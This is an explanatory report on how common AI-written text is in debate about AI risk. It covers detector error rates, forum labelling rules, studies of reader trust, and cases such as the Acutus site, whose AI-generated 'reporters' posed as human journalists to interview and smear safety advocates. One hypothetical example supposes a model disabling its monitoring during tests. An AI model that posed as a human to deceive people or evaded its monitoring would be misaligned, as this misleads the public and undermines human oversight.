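The table has no separate category for AI. An article about a misbehaving chatbot would probably fall under science and technology, while one about a lawsuit over the same incident might fall under law, where the rate is a third as high. A language model assigned the topics, and its labels matched those of human reviewers about 77% of the time on a sample of 100 articles, so the real differences between topics may be larger than the table shows.

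If we assume that Pangram missed 10% of AI text and had a false positive rate of 0.1%, the formula gives an estimate of about 18% for the share of science and technology articles that contained AI text. The estimate drops to about 15% if we instead use the 2.8% false positive rate from the worst year of the admissions-essay study, which also counted "mixed" verdicts.

How often Pangram flags articles depends as much on the newspaper as on the topic. It flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. At Boone Newsmedia, a newspaper group, it flagged 67.7% of science and technology articles. Someone who hears of an AI safety incident from a local news site is therefore far more likely to be reading AI-written text than someone who hears of it from a national paper.

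The researchers looked at 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed that the author had used AI. They also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human. Of the AI-generated articles, 41 contained at least one invented or incorrect claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong date, compared with 5 of the human ones. AI may not be the only cause, since newspapers that publish unedited AI text may also have fewer people checking facts. Still, a flag on a news article of this kind is a good reason to check the details.

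*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. The estimate was 32.8% for English-only pages, 29.5% for .com sites, and about 6% for .edu or .gov sites. The study doesn't break down its results by subject, so it doesn't provide a base rate for pages about AI.

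The researchers measured the open detector's false flags separately for different kinds of page and corrected each group's estimate. They also ran Binoculars, the perplexity method, on every English page. The open detector flagged about a tenth of the old English and bilingual pages. Both detectors flagged the same page only 0.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were unrelated.

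Someone checking a post about AI risk could use the same approach. Agreement between two detectors that work differently is much stronger evidence than either result alone, though requiring it means missing more AI text. Agreement between related detectors is less useful. The researchers excluded the commercial Pangram detector from their estimate because it tended to miss the same AI texts as the open version.

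Discussions of AI risk also take place on social media, where the share of AI text varies widely by platform. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reported an analysis by Pangram, which classified a quarter of posts over 250 words as AI-generated. It also found that AI had written or helped write nearly half of long articles on X, compared with about 10% of long posts on Substack. About 2% of Reddit replies were AI text.

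If a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, these base rates mean its flags would be right about 99% of the time for long X articles, 91% for Substack posts and 65% for Reddit replies. The Reddit figure is the least certain, because replies are short. Pangram's false positive rate on short reviews in the Chicago benchmark was as high as 0.8%. At that rate, about 40% of the flags behind the 2% figure for Reddit would be false.

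Pangram's sample isn't representative either. According to 404 Media, the company asked users of its browser extension to share their results, and analysed about a million posts. People who install an AI detector probably don't read the same things as everyone else. They may well read more about AI, so the figures could be closer to what followers of the AI-risk debate see than to what the general public sees, but nobody has tested that.

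### How forums and archives respond

LessWrong's 2025 policy let established users write with AI if they added significant value and vouched for the result, with a rough minimum of one minute's work per 50 words. First-time authors could not use AI text. The policy exempted labelled quotations in posts that analysed a model's output, and many posts about AI safety need such quotations.

Moderators enforced these rules partly by judging style, and one warned in 2025 that AI submissions had become much harder to recognise within a month or two. The moderator expected this method to stop working soon, particularly because moderators spent only a few minutes on each new user's submission. Detection software has held up better than that prediction might suggest. In Epoch AI's 2026 test, Pangram still caught every passage generated with a plain prompt.

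LessWrong has since tightened its rules. Authors must now put AI-written text in labelled blocks that name the model, although light editing by AI doesn't need a label. The site also now automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its AI detector, including posts by established users. The moderators argue that AI-generated text isn't testimony from the person who posts it.

Several users objected to the earlier policy. One non-native speaker, who had scored over 90 on the TOEFL, used a language model to check grammar and technical terms and couldn't guarantee that the result wouldn't look AI-written. They argued that the rule would exclude good ideas from other cultures. A moderator answered that exceptions would be impractical because moderators would have to investigate who deserved one. Another non-native speaker disagreed with the objection and suggested accepting a few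 errors or asking a person to check the text.

LessWrong now advises people who aren't fluent in English to write in their own language and ask a model for a direct translation. This is a reasonable compromise, but whether it works depends on how the detector handles translations. In the newspaper study, translating 300 English articles into 12 other languages lowered their AI scores on average, and human-written articles generally still passed. The researchers didn't test translation into English, which these writers would need.

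Other users thought the forum should judge a post only by its value, or that the rules would soon be unenforceable. Moderators replied that AI submissions were much worse on average and that checking them took too much time. They also thought people who lied about using AI would eventually get caught, because most contributors interact with the community repeatedly. That argument is weaker for someone who creates an account to report a single AI safety incident.

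LessWrong normally requires an AI agent to have a human collaborator who vouches for its post. But an agent may post alone if it has information that isn't widely known and has carefully concluded that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely. A real warning from an AI system could therefore appear on the forum, but a person could also pretend to be such a system. A detector couldn't distinguish the agent's post from one that a person had asked a model to write.

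The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement that hosts a lot of writing about AI risk, leaves more of the choice to readers. It first required authors to disclose AI writing. Some disclosed uses that didn't require disclosure, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026 the forum switched to automatic labels based on Pangram scores. Posts are labelled "Partly", "Mostly" or "~Entirely" AI-written, or get no label. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label, which reduces the risk of false accusations.

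Authors can see their label before publishing and can dispute it by emailing the moderators or reporting their own post. This gives honest authors a chance to get a wrong label corrected before anyone else sees it, but it also lets someone who wants to hide AI use keep editing a draft until the label disappears. The moderators called Pangram "remarkably accurate" in their own use but gave no error rates. They also didn't say whether the automatic check ignores quoted model output, which the forum recommends including in posts about how models behave.

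Most of the published objections concern the earlier disclosure rule. Some readers disliked reading a notice at the top of so many posts, a problem that automatic labels largely solve. One user's objection still applies. They argued that the policy focused too much on who drafted the words, because someone could repeat an AI's mistaken research in their own prose and need no label, while someone who had checked every claim and revised the text many times with AI would get one. Another user replied that they wanted to know whose words they were reading because they valued direct contact with other people. The label serves that purpose well, but it doesn't show whether the research is sound, which was the first user's concern.

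In November 2025, SocArXiv, an online archive of social science papers, stopped accepting most new papers about AI for about three months, according to its director, Philip Cohen. The archive wanted to reduce the pressure on its moderators, encourage authors of AI papers to publish elsewhere, and gain time to write a policy. It still accepted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case.

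The pause applied to papers based on their subject, regardless of who or what had written them. It therefore didn't require detecting AI-written text, but it heavily burdened human authors who wrote about AI. The policy that followed relies on human judgement, and Cohen says the archive "will not defer to automated systems". That avoids errors by detectors, but moderators make errors too, and the archive hasn't published a test of how often its moderators are wrong.

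Some AI-written text about AI incidents is openly labelled, such as the summaries in the OECD's incident monitor. A detector that flagged one of these summaries as AI-written would be correct, but the flag would not show whether the incident happened, because the evidence for that is in the original press reports.

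## How beliefs about authorship affect trust

An AI label or a detector's result matters to public debate only if it changes what readers think of a text or its author. Most text has no label, and readers tend to assume that a person wrote it.

### Messages without a label

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) had 647 American adults read an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you note from a friend, an application to work as a nanny, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four. The researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, another that Alex had sent a chatbot's text unchanged, and others that it could be either. The remaining participants received no information about authorship and heard no mention of AI until they had rated Alex.

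Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness. Zhu and Molnar standardised the ratings so that 0 is average and combined them. The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

| What participants knew | Average rating of Alex | Gap from the "Alex wrote it" group (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 | – |
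| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.07 higher (not significant) |
| Could be either | 0.13 | 0.43 lower |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 | 1.69 lower |

A *d* of 1.69 is very large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 95% of people who thought Alex wrote the email rated Alex above the average for the AI group. People who were told nothing about the email's origin rated Alex as highly as those who knew a person had written it. Just mentioning that AI might have been used lowered ratings by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.51) compared with saying nothing.

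The "could be either" group's ratings give a rough idea of how likely these participants thought AI authorship was. If they averaged the two certain cases, weighted by probability, then

probability of AI = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94)

or about one in five. Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, because 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that is a share of people, and most people who use AI for some messages write others themselves. Participants had used it for messages on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or 16% of days, so one in five may be a reasonable guess about a single email. It is harder to defend the participants who received no information. If they had allowed for even a 16% chance of AI, their average rating would have been about 0.18 instead of 0.43.

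*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second experiment seven months later found the same pattern. The 654 participants read other kinds of message, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. People who knew that AI had written the message thought the sender had made less effort and that the words reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. These judgements fully explained their lower opinion of the sender. In an article for The Conversation, Molnar adds that heavy users of AI were no more suspicious of unlabelled messages than people who never used it.

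Readers of AI-risk text may be more suspicious than this. Molnar told Dolan that he began the research because academics had become routinely vigilant about AI writing, and he wondered whether people elsewhere were too. Readers on forums where users argue about AI writing every week are probably more like academics in this respect.

### Opinions of the sender

Zhu and Molnar's experiments tested only messages written entirely by AI, but Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an "AI penalty" to the sender's reputation for both AI-assisted and fully AI-written messages. In a 2023 experiment on apologies that Zhu and Molnar summarise, the penalty was smaller when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct grammar.

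*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) argues that people see AI-assisted messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. If so, an AI label should reduce the credit a sender gets for a kind message and perhaps also the blame for a cruel one.

Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which a fictitious company apologised for a data breach. Participants found the apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive the company, if the company had used ChatGPT to help write it. An AI company that used a chatbot to write an apology for an AI safety incident could expect a similar reaction, even if every fact in the statement were correct.

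### Belief in the claim

AI labels have only a small effect on whether people believe a text. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed nearly 2,000 Americans headlines for 16 news stories, half of them true. Each story had an original headline and a ChatGPT version. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 2.66 percentage points, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.33.

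Labelling headlines as AI-written reduced belief in true ones about as much as in false ones, so the label didn't help readers tell true from false. It also reduced belief in human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled as AI-written. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals, by 0.23 points on a six-point scale. Labelling the AI versions lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, which roughly cancelled this advantage.

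Altay and Gilardi then tested how about 3,000 people in the US and UK interpreted the label. When participants were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered their ratings about as much as it did without an explanation. It had no detectable effect when they were told that AI had only polished a journalist's article or had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. Readers seem to assume that AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article unless told otherwise. Forum labels that distinguish "partly" from "entirely" AI-written posts may therefore be fairer to authors than a screenshot that just says "AI".

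The label may matter even less for longer texts that argue for a position. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as geoengineering or paying college athletes. Participants saw the message credited to an "expert AI model", credited to a human policy expert, or without a label. On average, the message moved support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

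The AI-labelled messages moved people 0.11 points more than the unlabelled ones (95% CI −1.73 to 1.96), so a label like this is unlikely to remove more than about a fifth of a message's effect. Messages with the human label moved people about one point more than those with the AI label, but the difference was not significant. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so they weren't ignoring the labels.

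These results are compatible with Altay and Gilardi's. Gallegos and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a difference of three points, so they could easily have missed an effect of 2.66. They also corrected the messages' factual errors and described the AI as an expert, which may have made the label less off-putting. Policy messages also give readers reasons to weigh, unlike headlines, which only make a claim. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* similarly reports that an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but that strong arguments partly made up for it.

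Readers can also lower their opinion of a source without changing their opinion of what it says. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged an adviser less competent once they knew it was an AI, but rated its advice just as highly and were equally willing to use it. Altay and Gilardi cite a study of full news articles in which an AI label reduced trust but not perceived accuracy or fairness. Listing the sources the AI had used restored much of the lost trust.

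An AI label may have very little effect on trust in plain informational texts. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 774 people rated a text that either had an AI label or gave no source. The labeled text was rated slightly less trustworthy (*d* = 0.14), but the difference was not statistically significant. The label also hardly affected whether people intended to act on the information or share it.

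The same survey of persuasion research includes an exception, an experiment in which people found arguments labeled as AI significantly less persuasive than identical ones credited to a human, especially a human expert. Part of that gap may come from the prestige of experts rather than dislike of AI.

None of these experiments used messages about AI risk, so the results may not apply to them. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm opinions. Someone who already thinks warnings about AI are hype might use an AI label as a reason to dismiss them, or might find it hypocritical to warn about AI in a chatbot's words. Another reader might assume that an AI knows more than most people about what AI can do. Researchers could easily test this by repeating the experiment with a message about mandatory safety tests for AI models, for example.

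Readers also don't always assume that a person wrote a policy message. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, 39% of participants who saw no label said a person had written the message, 31% said AI had, and the rest were unsure. Being asked who wrote the message may have made them think of AI, as the "could be either" instruction did for Zhu and Molnar's participants.

### Arguments and testimony

How much authorship should affect trust depends on the kind of claim. Readers can check an argument no matter who wrote it, but someone's report of what they saw, or of how confident they are, is evidence only if that person exists and means it.

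The best-known case for caring about authorship in the AI-risk debate is *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a LessWrong essay by the user TsviBT. TsviBT argues that readers can't verify most of what they read, so they rely on the writer. Someone who asserts a claim implies that they believe it for good reasons and will answer questions about it. They also stake some of their reputation on it, which lets others learn over time whom to trust on which subjects. A person who posts a model's text as their own seems to offer all of this but may be unable to provide any of it.

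The essay also explains why readers need to trace claims back to people. Suppose Carol tells David that Alice is a liar and Bob tells him she is a cheat, but both are relying on Eve. David should count them as one witness, not two. A chatbot's summary makes this hard to discover because it states what people generally say without revealing who said it first. Two posts about the same AI safety incident could mislead readers in the same way if both came from one anonymous account.

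TsviBT advises people not to post AI text if it contains something surprising that they haven't checked. If they have checked it, TsviBT argues, they could write something better themselves, and if it contains nothing surprising, they have little reason to post it.

Many readers objected in the comments on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. Some said they care mainly about whether a text is accurate, and that judging it by the mind behind it resembles an ad hominem attack. Another pointed out that the same complaint applies to human ghostwriters, who were too expensive to be a widespread problem. Several argued that people who can check a claim can't necessarily write it up well, since clear writing is a separate skill. Others thought the essay didn't cover the many cases between an unedited chatbot answer and human writing with one synonym suggested by a chatbot.

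Some commenters argued that language models have minds, or at least simulate an author. Another wrote that even if models have minds, the text still isn't the testimony of the person who posted it. That seems right, and it means the argument doesn't depend on whether models have minds.

One commenter compared a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, with a collection of war stories from Vietnam veterans. The number keeps its value even if a model produced it, because anyone with a computer can check it, but the stories lose all their value if a model made them up, even if nobody can tell.

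A lot of AI-risk text combines claims that others can check with personal judgements. A researcher might post that a model disabled its monitoring in 3 of 200 test runs, attach the code, and add that the result was surprising and has perhaps a 30% chance of recurring in a real product. Other researchers can rerun the code, but the surprise and the 30% estimate are useful only if they are the judgement of someone who knows the subject. If a chatbot drafted the post, it may have added "surprising" or changed "possible" to "likely", and the researcher may not have noticed.

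The researcher can fix this without rewriting the post. As another commenter noted, a person who shares an AI summary and says they have checked it closely is giving testimony about it. Readers need a named person who has read the text, endorses each claim and will answer questions.

When readers lack the time or knowledge to check an argument, its authorship can be weak evidence about whether to trust it. For example, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found that errors were far more common in articles flagged as AI-generated. But once a reader has checked an article's quotations and figures, the flag adds almost no evidence about its accuracy.

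### David Sacks on pacing AI

A dispute in September 2026 shows how easily readers can shift from judging an argument to asking who wrote it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay calling on AI companies to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. The investor David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied on X. According to *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026), readers ran his reply through the detector Pangram within minutes, and it classified the reply as entirely AI-generated. Sacks answered that such detectors were bogus.

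Ronacher, a programmer, used a model to outline the post. In the outline, Sacks tells the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since they dominate the field and say their lead is growing. He concedes that he can't see their unreleased models. He also says slowing down would serve their commercial interests and allow a better debate about regulation than Senator Bernie Sanders's call to "shut it all down" would.

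Pangram's verdict is good evidence about the wording. Suppose AI writes a quarter of such posts, and Pangram catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.8% of human posts, its worst rate on short reviews in the Chicago benchmark. About 97% of flagged posts would then be AI-written, so "bogus" is too strong. But the verdict can't show whether Sacks gave a model detailed notes, had it polish a draft, or asked it for a reply and posted the result. Ronacher says that people who use a model as a writing assistant often get a 100% AI verdict on posts that feel like their own.

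The verdict also doesn't affect whether Sacks was right. Readers can compare the companies' revenue and market share with their competitors' and judge for themselves whether a slowdown would be profitable. The outline doesn't depend on anything Sacks has seen, and he says he has no inside knowledge of the unreleased models.

In his own experiment, Ronacher had Claude Opus 5 write a post from the outline, and Pangram rated it 100% AI. He then rewrote it by hand, keeping the ideas and general structure but changing every sentence. Both versions contain the same argument, so any good objection to it applies to both.

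One part of the post does depend on Sacks, because readers want to know whether a presidential adviser means it when he tells AI companies to go ahead and slow down. He published the statement under his own name, so they can hold him to it no matter who wrote it.

### Jonathan Alpert in the *New York Times*

Authorship matters more in the case of Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist whose November 2026 essay in the *New York Times* Pangram rated over 70% AI-generated. Readers can assess his argument against cutting off relatives over politics, as they can Sacks's argument, but the essay, unlike a post on X, was covered by the newspaper's promise to readers about how its contributors write. Since May, the *Times* had forbidden contributors to use generative AI even to "clean up" or "improve" their work, Harrison Dupré reports.

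Alpert says that he wrote the essay himself and has only occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. But when Harrison Dupré ran Pangram on his articles from the 2010s, including a 2012 essay in the same newspaper, it rated them 100% human, so his style then doesn't seem to have resembled a chatbot's. Alpert replied that his writing had changed over the years and that many editors had helped shape it. That is possible, but his flagged articles appeared in several publications, so different editors would have had to push his prose in the same direction. AI use seems the more likely explanation, although the scores can't prove it or show what he used it for.

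Alpert also says that his articles draw on his clinical work. Readers can't check what his clients told him, so they have to take his word for any claim that rests on it. He has said publicly that the articles reflect his own experience, so readers can hold him responsible if that turns out to be false.

He suspects that some of the accusations were politically motivated. Even if the detector is neutral, people are probably more likely to run it on essays they dislike. Writers with unpopular opinions would then face more accusations, both true and false. This could happen to writers on either side of the AI-risk debate.

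### The liar's dividend

People who know that convincing fakes exist have a reason to doubt real evidence, and anyone the evidence embarrasses can exploit that doubt. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. For example, a company could respond to a true report of an AI safety incident by suggesting that a chatbot made it up.

The most direct evidence comes from politics. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments in which over 15,000 American adults read about real political scandals. Politicians gained support when they falsely dismissed written reports as misinformation, but this largely failed against video. Text therefore seems more vulnerable to false denials, perhaps because people have always known that anyone can make up a written story.

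Those politicians said the story was false, which is a stronger claim than saying AI wrote it. Altay and Gilardi tested something closer to the weaker claim. When they labelled human-written headlines as AI-generated, perceived accuracy fell by 2.11 percentage points and willingness to share fell by 3.61 points. A company that responds to a news report only by saying "AI wrote this" may therefore gain very little.

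An individual witness has more to lose from suspected AI authorship, because readers have to judge the person as well as the claim. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, the mere possibility of AI authorship made people think noticeably less of the sender. Nobody has tested this on whistleblowers. If it applies to them, a critic could damage an engineer's account of an AI safety incident just by asking whether ChatGPT wrote it.

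The evidence so far for general distrust, a separate danger, is weaker for text than for video. Altay and Gilardi cite research in which learning about deepfakes made people more likely to think real videos were fake. In their own experiments, AI labels on some headlines did not reduce belief in the unlabelled ones or trust in the news. Schiff and colleagues found that politicians' false claims of misinformation did not lower general trust in the media.

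Because detectors are known to make errors, someone who used AI can deny it by saying that detectors are unreliable. A writer who was wrongly flagged would say the same thing. Published error rates let readers judge how likely a false positive is instead of accepting or rejecting every result.

Some loss of trust is reasonable even if nobody is exploiting it. Suppose half of all anonymous insider accounts of AI safety incidents are genuine. If chatbots make fabrication so easy that the number of false accounts triples while the number of genuine ones stays the same, only a quarter of all accounts will be genuine. A careful reader should then trust each new account less, including the true ones.

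Independent evidence can restore much of that trust. If a reporter is ten times as likely to find a colleague who confirms the account when it is genuine as when it is false, a confirmation raises the probability that it is genuine from 25% to about 77%. The calculation is the same whether the engineer wrote the account alone or with a chatbot.

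## How AI-written claims about AI spread

Readers can trust or doubt a claim only if they see it, and most claims reach hardly anyone. Somebody has to publish the claim, people with an audience may share it, and other outlets or AI search tools may then repeat it. Language models have made publishing very easy, but the extra text affects public debate only if others pass it on.

Suppose a source publishes *N* items. Each finds *r* readers on its own and has a probability *p* of catching the attention of someone who passes it on to an audience of *A*. Then

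expected readers = *N* × (*r* + *p* × *A*)

In an invented example where each item gets 50 readers of its own and has a 1% chance of being shared with an audience of 100,000, the average item gets 1,050 readers, 1,000 of them through sharing. Publishing ten times as many items would bring in ten times as many readers only if the chance of a share stayed the same. It would probably fall, because people with large audiences don't share ten times as much when there is ten times as much to read. Hiding AI authorship doesn't change the number of items published, but it could raise the chance of a share if people would refuse to share something they knew a model had written.

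AI clearly raises *N*. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI to write articles. With AI, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found its articles about as persuasive as before. The study doesn't show that the site gained influence, since participants read the articles only because the researchers supplied them.

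NewsGuard, which vets news sources, now tracks more than 3,700 AI spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*. The time people spend reading news can't have grown thirteenfold in that time, so many of these sites probably have very few readers.

### The Wire by Acutus

The Wire by Acutus, a site with very few readers, went online on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in under four months. About 15% of them covered AI, and some attacked AI safety advocates. The site named no editors or reporters but described its content as "expert-sourced journalism".

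Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published by Model Republic on 24 April 2026, describes how an email exposed the news site Acutus. Earlier that month, someone using the name Michael Chen, who claimed to be a reporter, emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email included the article's full title, used loaded wording and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston found no trace of a Michael Chen at Acutus, and the detector Pangram rated the email fully AI-generated.

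Johnston then ran Pangram on all 94 articles. It classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written. Detector error can't explain this, because even at 2.8%, the highest false positive rate in the admissions-essay study, 94 human-written articles would produce only two or three flags.

The website's code was even better evidence, and anyone could read it in a browser. It included a field for "AI Background Context", a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and settings for an "AI interviewer". The site's public database also recorded how the software had produced each article. An automated reviewer listed problems, and the median time between resolving an article's first problem and its last was 44 seconds. The site published 42 of the articles while they were still marked "needs_revision". Johnston could therefore read much of the articles'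 production history directly instead of inferring it from their wording, as a detector must.

Acutus went unexposed for almost four months, during which it contacted at least one other AI safety group. *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes an email the group received from "Michael Chen" in February. But hiding its use of AI did not bring readers to Acutus. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site. In Plagiarism Today's view, the articles were so poor and unfocused that nobody would have had reason to read them even if humans had written them.

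The disguise worked better on the people Acutus interviewed. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, apparently answered questions from software and then shared the article on LinkedIn, describing Acutus as the work of independent journalists. He might well have refused to answer if he had known.

An article can also do harm without many readers. One Acutus piece attacked John Sherman, a broadcaster and AI safety advocate, for remarks on his podcast about people burning down data centres. Acutus said it had contacted every listed client of Sherman's separate video business to ask whether they would keep working with him. If it did, the accusation reached clients who could drop him, without anyone having to share the article.

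### Who was behind Acutus

Johnston had much weaker evidence about who ran the site than about how it worked. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of the four posts on X, and an Acutus article quoted him. Novus's published client list includes Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Tom's Hardware reports in *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* that Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund set up to oppose state regulation of AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave that fund $25 million in 2025, according to election records cited by Gizmodo.

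Johnston thought these links, and the overlap between Acutus's articles and the interests of Novus's clients, suggested that Novus operated the site and that Leading the Future might be using it to promote its politics. These suspicions are reasonable, but the published links are business relationships and donations, and none is a payment for Acutus. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* calls the connection to OpenAI circumstantial.

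Leading the Future said it had not known about Acutus and did not use it. In a statement quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, it added that an outside vendor appeared to have used the platform and that it had dropped the vendor. This partly supports Johnston by connecting Acutus to one of the fund's contractors, but it doesn't show what the contractor used the site for or who paid.

OpenAI says that it doesn't direct Leading the Future and that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity. A spokesperson for the fund told Transformer that neither the fund nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). The publication Obsolete reports that the head of Build American AI, the fund's sister organisation, called OpenAI a funder in a text message, but OpenAI disputed this. Johnston's article includes no response from Hynes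 or Novus.

Some of this uncertainty disappeared as the story spread. Johnston's headline said the fund "appears to be funding" the site, but Plagiarism Today later described the site as "backed by massive companies, Super PACs and PR firms". People can make a claim sound more certain when they repeat it, whether or not AI wrote any of it.

### Matt Shumer's essay

AI-assisted text can reach a large audience. For example, Shumer's essay on AI and jobs, which was written with help from AI, has reportedly had more than 80 million views (Wikipedia, *Something Big Is Happening*). However, X's view counter isn't always reliable, and it doesn't measure how many people read the whole essay, which is nearly 5,000 words long.

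Mediaite was already quoting a critic who called Matt Shumer's essay on AI AI-generated when it had 33 million views. TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) put the count at 50 million on 11 February, the day after he posted it. By that evening it had passed 60 million, according to Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*, which reported his admission that AI had helped him with the essay.

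The view count kept rising and stood at 73 million the next morning. Many readers probably never heard about the AI help, so the rise doesn't prove that they didn't care about it. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a shortened version that Fortune published on 11 February, Shumer (2026) thanks three people for reviewing drafts but doesn't mention AI help. Growth slowed after the admission, but it slows for any viral post, so the view counts can't show whether the news put anyone off.

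Critics dismissed the essay because AI had helped write it, while defenders took that help as proof of its argument. The *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle argued that if AI-generated "word salad" could convince so many people that AI would be hugely disruptive, critics should take that prospect more seriously. Shumer similarly told *New York* magazine's Intelligencer that if an essay written with AI's help got millions of views, it was "clearly good enough".

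The success of Shumer's essay is some evidence that AI can help produce popular writing, but much weaker evidence for the essay's main claim, that AI will soon do most of the work of lawyers, accountants and doctors. Many exaggerated essays went viral before chatbots could write them. Shumer also spent more than an hour answering the model's first set of questions, so the essay's success doesn't show what the model could have done alone.

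The essay's main fault is drawing broad conclusions from very little evidence. Shumer writes that he can describe an app, leave for four hours and return to a finished product that is "usually perfect". Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, objects that Shumer overstates the models' reliability and gives no data. A count of how many apps worked out of, say, 100 attempts would have helped, but it would have covered only programming, and the essay also warns that no work done on a computer is safe in the medium term.

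Others object to its framing. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) point out a tension between Shumer's claim that a few people are shaping the future and his claim that anyone can now build an app from a short description. They also think that comparing AI to the start of the Covid pandemic was bound to frighten people. Some of the predictions can't yet be called wrong. Shumer cites a forecast that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and most of that period is still to come.

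In *Something Big Is Being Sold*, Kumar checked the essay claim by claim and concluded that almost nothing in it was a lie, but he thought it misled readers by leaving out context. If so, neither checking each sentence separately nor running the essay through a detector would reveal the problem.

Shumer says his essay succeeded because most good writing about AI is too technical, and he wrote something his parents could understand. AI may have made the essay easier to understand by helping with the phrasing. If so, it would have increased the essay's reach by improving one text, not by producing many.

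### Getting past editors

In *The "world" according to AI pushers*, Nahman complains that traditional publishers used to ask who an author was and what they stood to gain before giving their ideas an audience. But editors don't always turn away authors who have something to gain. Fortune republished Shumer's essay within a day and identified him as the head of an AI company.

Hiding AI authorship matters more when an editor would reject a text for being AI-written. In August 2025 Wired, Business Insider and other publications removed articles by a freelance writer who apparently didn't exist. The OECD's *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* (2025) describes invented quotations and sources that nobody could verify. The deception gave the articles the existing readership of well-known publications, which Acutus never had.

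A misinformation site can use an invented reporter without using AI. Science Feedback's *Slay News' Frank Bergman isn't a real person* investigated a site with a fictitious byline. When the owner of the *Los Angeles Times* shared one of the site's false articles about Covid vaccines on X, his post drew more than 140,000 views. The investigation doesn't attribute the article to AI, and the share would have spread a human-written falsehood just as widely.

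### AI search tools

AI search tools, such as ChatGPT with web search, answer questions by finding relevant pages and citing them, so an obscure page can get readers even if nobody shares it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, a May 2026 audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four of these tools. The answers cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 of these and ran it through the detector Pangram, which rated about 16% as AI-generated.

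| Search tool | Share of cited sources rated AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

Allaham and Diakopoulos treat the 16% as a minimum. They had tested Pangram on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it missed 31.4% of them. Correcting the 16% for that miss rate and a false positive rate of 0.1% gives an estimate of about 23%. The true figure may be lower than 23%, because people may have written some of the 105 articles.

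That is close to the estimate of 24% for web pages in general in August 2026. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different detectors and definitions. It gives no sign that search tools prefer AI text, but they don't seem to filter much of it out either.

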